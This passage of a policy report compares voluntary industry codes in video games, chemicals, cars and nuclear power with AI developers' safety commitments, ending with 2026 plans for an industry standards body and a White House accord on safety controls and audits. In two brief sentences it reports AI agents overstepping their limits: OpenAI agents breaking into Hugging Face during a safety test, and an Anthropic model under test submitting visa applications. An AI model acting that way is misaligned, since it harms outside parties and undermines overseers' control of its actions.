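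The companies probably benefited too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the programme began. The public may have become better at telling careful companies from careless ones, or membership may have protected both. King and Lenox had warned of the second possibility, that a shared code could act as a "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike.

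The association began requiring outside certification in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* compared 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the requirement had no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, however, so a modest benefit could be hard to detect.

### Cars

The European Parliament wanted a law limiting carbon dioxide emissions from new cars and objected in principle to a voluntary agreement with carmakers. In June 1998 the European Commission (1998) promised Parliament that it would consider binding legislation if talks with the European carmakers' association, ACEA, failed. The talks succeeded, and ACEA promised to cut average emissions from its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. Japanese and Korean carmakers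 promised to meet the same target by 2009.

Unlike Responsible Care, this code set a numerical target and a deadline. National governments supplied data on new cars and monitored progress jointly with the Commission, and the Commission announced in advance that it might introduce a law if the industry missed the target, according to CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules*. ACEA put average emissions in 2002 at 163 grams, already below its interim target of 165–170 for 2003, but warned that further cuts would be much harder, according to Just Auto's *CO2 emissions from new cars falling in Europe*.

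The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the final results, in grams per kilometre:

| Carmakers | 2000 | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European (target 140 by 2008) | 169.2 | 160.7 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese (target 140 by 2009) | 179.6 | 169.7 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean (target 140 by 2009) | 184.2 | 167.5 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

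European carmakers missed their voluntary target for new cars' average CO2 emissions by 12.3 grams per kilometre. The average was about 185 grams in 1995, so they achieved roughly 73% of the cut they had promised. Some of that cut would have happened without the promise, but we can't tell how much because no similar group of carmakers stayed out of the agreement for comparison.

By 2006 the EU's environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, saw "no way" for manufacturers to reach the target in time, according to Just Auto's *EU plans CO2 limit laws*. The Commission announced its plan for a law in February 2007. European carmakers' average emissions fell by about 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, and by nearly 5 grams a year over the next three years. The coming law was probably one reason. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigned for the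 law, also credits record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2. The Commission thought the recession had changed what people bought.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, to take full effect in 2015, and made carmakers pay for any excess. According to its preamble, the EU would miss its goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures. The voluntary agreement had therefore delayed a law by up to eleven years. It may also have made the law easier to write, since the EU already had a system for measuring emissions and a decade of figures.

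The law also had problems. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert found that carmakers reduced their official emission ratings by 14%, partly with better technology and partly by gaming the tests. He concluded that the standard missed its target and did more harm than good overall, but calculated that it would have been worth having with better enforcement. Weak enforcement can therefore undermine a law as well as an industry code.

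### Nuclear power

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Some members of Congress wanted a moratorium on new plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, temporarily stopped issuing operating licences. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. The companies that ran the plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of the year.

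The institute sends teams to inspect each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. It grades the plants, keeps the reports confidential, and tells the assembled chief executives how everyone did. An executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues who know that another serious accident anywhere could close their own plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard book on the institute, takes its title from this shared risk. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and considers the grades when setting premiums, so a poor grade also costs money.

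The institute was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice shown the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The companies were already heavily regulated, and they were trying to keep regulation from getting much worse and to save their industry.

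Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Emergency shutdowns became much less frequent in the 1980s, which fits his view. But the regulator tightened its own rules and stationed inspectors at the plants in the same years, and every operator joined the institute, so we can't use non-members as a comparison to separate the institute's effect from the regulator's. Both also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

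### Comparing the five codes

| | Companies covered | Who checked | Penalty for a breach | Visibility of failure | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Video games** | Many publishers and thousands of shops | The board for ratings, the FTC for sales | Shops refuse unrated games; bad publicity for shops that sell to children | High once the FTC began its surveys | Threat of sales bans, which courts kept striking down |
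| **Online advertising** | Two full members in 2002, about 100 in 2015 | A private company, with less and less detail | Little in the early years | Low, since people can't see tracking | Threat of a privacy law, which faded after 2001 |
| **Chemicals** | 130 to 160 | The companies themselves, until outside certification | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | High for accidents, low for pollution without a public register | General threat of stricter rules |
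| **Cars** | Three associations of large carmakers | Governments and the Commission | A law if the target was missed | High, with one published figure a year | Explicit threat of a law, carried out in 2009 |
| **Nuclear power** | A few dozen | Inspectors from the industry's institute, and a public regulator | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible closure | High for accidents, low for the institute's grades | A regulator already in place |

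Outside checking seems to matter a lot. The two codes with the clearest signs of success, in games and nuclear power, both used inspectors or mystery shoppers from outside the company being tested. Responsible Care relied on self-assessment in the years when it did not measurably reduce pollution. But carmakers missed the target in their agreement despite excellent monitoring. The monitoring did make the failure impossible to dispute, and made it much easier to argue for a law.

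The best evidence on three of the codes came from governments. The FTC ran the shopping surveys, EU governments collected the figures on cars, and US law forced chemical companies to disclose their toxic releases. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. So even someone who hopes a voluntary code will make further regulation unnecessary may need a reporting rule to find out whether the code is working.

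A code is more likely to work in an industry with few companies, because they can watch each other and each has more to lose from a scandal, though the carmakers showed that this doesn't guarantee success. King and Lenox concluded that a code may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't belong to the industry. A public regulator can do this, as one does for nuclear power and for US stockbrokers' self-regulation, but independent certifiers, the press or campaign groups might too. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business summary of King's research, adds that successful programmes have some way to revise their rules as they grow.

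### When a commitment is more than symbolic

Companies that sign a code may or may not intend to follow it. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined what makes them follow through. It used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act, and looked at whether the sites that had committed to regulate themselves improved their compliance.

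Sites were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be a useful addition to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

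The result on threats can be reconciled with the theory of forestalling, in which a stronger threat produces a stronger code, because signing a code and keeping it are different decisions. A threat can persuade reluctant companies to sign, and those companies are the most likely to do as little as possible afterwards. Short and Toffel also studied sanctions against particular sites, whereas forestalling concerns a law that would cover a whole industry. A government that has used the threat of a law to obtain a code should therefore keep watching companies after they sign. The FTC more or less stopped doing so in online advertising after 2001.

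Companies that volunteer under close surveillance may also differ from those that volunteer without it. A site that volunteers when nobody is threatening it may have been planning to improve anyway. Short and Toffel attribute the pattern to companies' sense of obligation, which an explicit threat can undermine, but researchers can't observe this directly.

### What five cases can show

These five cases are well known because something dramatic happened or because good data existed, so they are not a random sample. Jennifer Nash, writing in a volume for the US National Academies, observed that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Codes therefore tend to appear where problems are already serious, and comparing such an industry with a cleaner one would make codes look worse than they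 are. The five cases also include no industry that considered a code and never adopted one.

The cases show that shops can become much better at enforcing a voluntary rating, that companies in a prominent industry code can go years without cutting pollution any faster than companies outside it, and that a missed promise can lead to a law. They don't show how often any of this happens. The five industries also differ in monitoring, penalties, size, visibility and backstop, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of one feature from the others. All five industries faced some outside threat, so they provide little evidence about codes that companies adopt under no pressure.

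Studies with thousands of plants do better on some of these points, but they still disagree. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found researchers arguing "with equal conviction" that voluntary pollution programmes work, do nothing or do harm. King and Lenox pointed out that their own study covered many plants but only one code. The strongest designs also need companies that did not join, for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that in other concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effect difficult to identify. Frontier AI is also concentrated, so a convincing study of an AI code may be harder to produce than the studies of Responsible Care were.

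### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Nuclear power is the most favorable comparison for an AI code. In both industries, a few companies run complicated technology, and a disaster at one would probably make the public angry at all of them. But US nuclear operators around 1980 were mostly local monopolies with government-regulated prices, and King and Lenox list this lack of competition among the reasons for the institute's success. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers couldn't leave. It could also share what it had learned without helping a rival. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers within weeks, and sharing some of what it knows about safety could help rivals build better models.

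AI also has no standard measure like grams of CO2 per kilometre, which lets anyone compare two carmakers' averages. Two AI developers may run different tests and set different thresholds for concern. In this respect AI safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care, whose members chose their own targets. A developer can follow its framework faithfully and still take more risk than a competitor with a stricter one.

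AI also changes faster than these industries did. Games retailers took more than a decade to cut sales to minors from 85% to 13%, and more than eight years passed between the European carmakers' promise and the Commission's plan for a law. Both industries had time to learn from failures that were individually small, such as a teenager buying the wrong game. AI developers replace their leading models in months. The catastrophes that most concern legislators have never happened, so a clean record is weak evidence that a code is working.

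A nuclear operator that ignored its industry's institute faced federal inspectors who already knew the plant and could have it shut down. California's SB 53 also provides for penalties, but it created no inspectorate to detect breaches. The state relies largely on developers' own reports and on employees willing to speak up.

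## Whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, at an international summit in Seoul, and in their own safety frameworks. The White House and Seoul commitments carry no fines. The frameworks carried none at first, but under SB 53 California can now seek penalties from a large developer that violates its framework. These commitments are all in writing, so researchers have been able to compare what companies promised with what they did.

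### What the companies promised to report

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish a report with every significant new model, covering its limitations, its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, and to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments didn't include advance notice of training runs. They applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company catching up with the leaders could argue that it didn't have to publish a report.

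The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the voluntary commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define when a risk would be intolerable and what the company would do if a model reached that point. In the extreme case, signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information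 to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more details with their home governments "as appropriate", which left a lot to the companies' judgement.

Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Each company promised that if tests showed a model had a certain dangerous ability, the company would have certain safeguards in place before going further.

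These policies commit companies to telling governments little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, compared what they say about notifying authorities. OpenAI reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Meta will send authorities summaries of the risks from internal use "as appropriate". Anthropic has detailed procedures for reporting incidents, but it wrote them to comply with laws in California and the EU. The institute found nothing on the subject from xAI or Mistral.

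### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum publishes technical reports, including some on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and helps its members warn each other of problems.

Under an agreement announced in 2025, the forum's members can share information about flaws in safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the forum said members had shared such information. The Future of Life Institute noted that the forum didn't say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often members exchange warnings.

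### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of these commitments. It covers all 16 companies that signed: the original seven, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its own models for dangerous abilities. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

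The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Averages for each commitment were:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Adversarial testing | 3 | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
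| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two figures for protecting model weights because its abstract counts Palantir as scoring zero, while its table gives Palantir full marks. Companies scored lowest in this area with either figure. Scores in the strongest area are inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically got all four points, which added 13 percentage points to each of those companies' totals.

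All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. This doesn't show that the forum made them behave better. Its members included the leading developers, which had the most reason to do this work anyway, and belonging to the forum helped companies earn one of the points.

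A score of 53% also doesn't mean that companies kept 53% of their promises. The scores depended on what companies disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well and said nothing about it scored zero on that commitment, although some secrecy about security is sensible. But some of the scoring was generous: Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

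The study also can't show what companies would have done without the commitments. Some tested their models for dangerous abilities before 2023 and might have continued anyway. The researchers recommended that future signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they had done about each commitment, and in particular what they had changed.

### The Seoul commitments after the deadline

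The Seoul commitments are easier to check because a company has either published a framework or it hasn't. When the deadline arrived in February 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories on whether they had kept them. No company got higher than a B-, and six got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

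By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Future of Life Institute examined seven of the signatories in 2026 and found that five had published frameworks. The other two, France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu.ai), had not done so by June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

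A published safety framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many of the frameworks said that a company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, which made it hard to tell later whether the company had kept its commitment. Seven of the 12 gave internal auditors no role.

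These low scores don't show that companies broke the Seoul commitments, which didn't require them to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. Managing AI risks is also a much newer practice than managing aircraft risks. But a company that adopted all the best practices in the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

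The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade a wider range of safety practices on a scale up to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. The grades partly reflect the institute's own priorities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely. None of these assessments covers the industry accord of September 2026 or the standards body planned under it.

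### Promises that companies changed

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company dropping a commitment. Its original framework implied that it would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It removed this commitment in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the most demanding safeguards into the industry-wide category.

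Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It said its tests had turned out ambiguous, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It judged that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and it saw little political support for regulation. It also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were at first negative about the change to Anthropic's pause commitment but became more positive. They point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could be very expensive. They thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company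 wouldn't follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months.

They also saw drawbacks. A pause by a leading developer would have been a dramatic warning to governments, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the model's release would not have the same effect. Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and other companies could use its decision as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more in return.

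The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul commitments. All four companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. But the commitments also let a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did, and nobody is responsible for deciding which provision takes priority. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes a similar complaint about an earlier revision of Anthropic's policy, in May 2025. Critics thought the revision made the policy weaker, but no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty. Rost rated voluntary commitments as "failing"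 on four of six tests of good governance, including accountability, though these are one person's judgements.

### Groundwork for laws or a way to delay them

One reading of this record is that the commitments built practices that laws later adopted. Anthropic says that frameworks like its own helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for these laws. SB 53 and the Seoul commitments both call for thresholds, safeguards and protection of model weights. California's legislators also acknowledged that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice.

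It's harder to show that these laws would not have passed without the commitments. Legislators might have borrowed similar rules from other industries. But the frameworks probably made the laws easier to pass, since a legislator could point to companies that already did what the bill required.

The other interpretation is that the commitments delayed regulation without binding companies. There is strong evidence that they weren't binding. Eight companies missed a public deadline by at least nine months, and at least four weakened a central promise, apparently without any formal penalty. There is much weaker evidence that the commitments delayed regulation. The White House said from the start that it wanted binding rules, and within months President Biden ordered companies to report large training runs. His successor revoked that order in January 2025. The United States still has no federal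 reporting rule for frontier developers, but the change of president explains this at least as well as the voluntary commitments do.

The timing of the retreat fits the theory of forestalling fairly well, since voluntary codes should weaken when the threat of a law fades, as seems to have happened in online advertising. Federal policy turned against AI regulation in 2025, and Anthropic named the political climate as one of its reasons for changing course in 2026. But its models were also approaching the levels at which its promises would become burdensome, and several states and the EU were passing or enforcing laws. We can't tell how much each cause contributed.

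Both readings may be right about different promises. Companies have kept their promises to publish information more reliably than their promises to stop, and legislators have mainly made publication mandatory. SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. Anthropic now has a compliance framework for its legal duties, separate from its voluntary policy.

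A voluntary scheme also applies only to the companies that sign it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments. Technology for monitoring AI models doesn't remove this problem. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, and found that the basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial products. But he concluded that they were ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills.

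Companies outside a scheme can also weaken the commitments of those inside it. Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause commitment was competition from less careful developers. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but argue that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation, which would also apply to its rivals.

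## The plan for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set common safety standards for companies that build the most advanced AI models. They based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US stockbrokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA, but the three companies intended to run their body without government oversight, although they had not wanted this at first.

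### Voluntary reviews and export controls

In late May 2026 President Trump postponed a White House ceremony for an order on AI oversight because he worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Less than two weeks later he signed an order that let the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Developers could decline to take part, and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

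The administration had other ways to slow a release. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these interventions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

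In the theory of forestalling, companies offer a code because they fear a law. These companies were more immediately worried that officials would decide on each release case by case. Fixed rules would also be a burden, but the companies could plan around them.

### Two proposals for a supervised body

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a US-led standards body. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), the body would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous.

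Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the process was proven, participation would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States, as Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The federal government would oversee the body and industry would pay for most of it. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

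Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Supporters hoped it would please both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking and AI companies frustrated by the administration's inconsistency. Claims Journal noted that it was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it, or what part the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies.

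### How the supervisor dropped out

The White House drafted an executive order for a body run jointly by government and industry. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it stalled because it didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

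The effect of this lobbying is unclear. Trump was already worried in May about slowing the industry, so he may have needed little persuading. The dispute was also within the industry. Three large developers wanted a body with a public supervisor, while another large developer and the main supplier of AI chips objected to new oversight.

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, Wallstreetcn's 李 reported. The three companies were already in talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group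 Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027.

The matter had recently become more urgent because a group of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test.

### How FINRA works

FINRA's power comes from a federal statute, the Securities Exchange Act, which requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA. A broker that objects to FINRA's rules can't resign and carry on trading, whereas a company can leave most voluntary codes and stay in business.

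FINRA drafts its own rules and submits them to the SEC, which normally invites public comment before approving or rejecting them. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can change its rules on its own initiative. FINRA's staff inspect member firms and can demand documents and testimony. If they find a breach, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

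FINRA also runs something close to an incident-reporting system. Firms must report certain events, such as serious customer complaints and their own violations of securities law, within 30 days of learning of them. They also file statistics on written complaints every quarter. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for failures that included not reporting tens of thousands of customer complaints. So an industry body can enforce reporting, at least when its members can't leave.

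Public supervision both strengthens and limits FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power on its own. But supervision doesn't guarantee good inspections. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board concluded that the organization's examiners had missed several chances to investigate the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars.

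### What the companies have planned

The Standards Authority would help outside testers examine models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific practices. The table compares this plan with FINRA.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
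|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Federal statute | None |
| **Public supervisor** | The SEC | None |
| **Membership** | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Undecided |
| **Rules** | FINRA drafts them and the SEC approves them | The authority would set them, including which models need assessment |
| **Checks** | Inspections, with power to demand records | Support for outside testing; undecided whether the authority would run tests itself |
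| **Incident reports** | Compulsory, many within 30 days | The authority would write the rules; no recipient or deadline announced |
| **Outside auditors** | A separate body under the SEC registers and inspects them | The authority would certify them |
| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not announced |
| **Board** | Public members outnumber industry members | Candidates under discussion |

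The plan's biggest gaps are in membership and penalties. Wallstreetcn's 李 reported that Meta and many developers of openly available models would probably not be assessed in the first round, but could be later if their models became capable enough. A developer that fails an assessment might lose a certificate or face no penalty.

The value of the incident reports would depend on who receives them. Sharing them among members could help those companies avoid repeating each other's mistakes, and the Frontier Model Forum already lets its members share warnings this way. But if only members received the reports, governments couldn't use them to make policy, and outsiders couldn't tell whether incidents were becoming more common. Without a penalty for failing to report, developers would also have the most reason to withhold the most embarrassing incidents.

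The authority's relationship with existing government testers is also undecided. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models. Some people in the companies' working group doubted that the center had enough resources and wanted to add further tests.

The authority's independence may depend heavily on who runs it. The people under discussion in September included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

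### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after news of the authority's name broke, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their chief executives had opposed new oversight. The accord is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

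Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers in the accord: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The controls should track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and stop it from hacking into other systems. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls work. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), a committee of the company's own board then reviews the reports from internal and external auditors.

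Neither Duball nor Rugaber and colleagues mention any duty to send these reports to the government or publish them. On this point the accord seems weaker than the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised a public report with every significant new model. The accord may have more effect inside the companies, because directors who have read a critical audit will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about a problem.

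Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories left open the possibility that the steps could become law. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

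In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman said the task force acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He once supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC. A White House instruction can quickly produce reports, but a later administration can withdraw it without delay, and Congress has still not passed a law that requires them.

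### Auditors without agreed standards

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each of the six companies should have an internal team monitoring model safety, an outside auditor, and a published timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

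The deadline for hiring auditors awkwardly falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards the auditors will use. The standards are also internal to each company, so, as with Responsible Care, two companies could both pass while taking very different risks.

The companies may also have to choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify them. "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*) describes a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the problem is real. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

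Accounting offers a precedent. Until 2002, US accounting firms largely reviewed each other's audits of public companies. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress replaced that system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers and inspects auditors under the SEC's supervision. The board now also covers brokers' auditors. The Standards Authority would do a similar job for AI, but its founders would be companies that the auditors examine.

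Good auditors would also need reliable methods, but Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations make a similar point. Models quickly master existing tests, and a certificate means little once the developer has changed the system. An auditor can more easily check whether a company followed its own procedures, which is useful but doesn't establish that the model is safe.

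### Whether it can work without a public supervisor

Critics doubt that companies will put safety first if nobody can force them to. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected worse ones as models improved.

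The experience of other industries mostly supports the critics. The nuclear industry's institute and FINRA are both backed by a regulator. Video game ratings worked without one, but large retailers and the FTC's surveys kept pressure on the industry. AI companies could face similar pressure if big customers or insurers required an AI authority's approval.

The three companies can fairly reply that they wanted a supervisor and the government didn't provide one, so the choice in September was between an unsupervised body and none. An unsupervised body could still develop tests and train auditors, and a government could adopt that work later. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at Jia's university, saw the White House accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including on safety.

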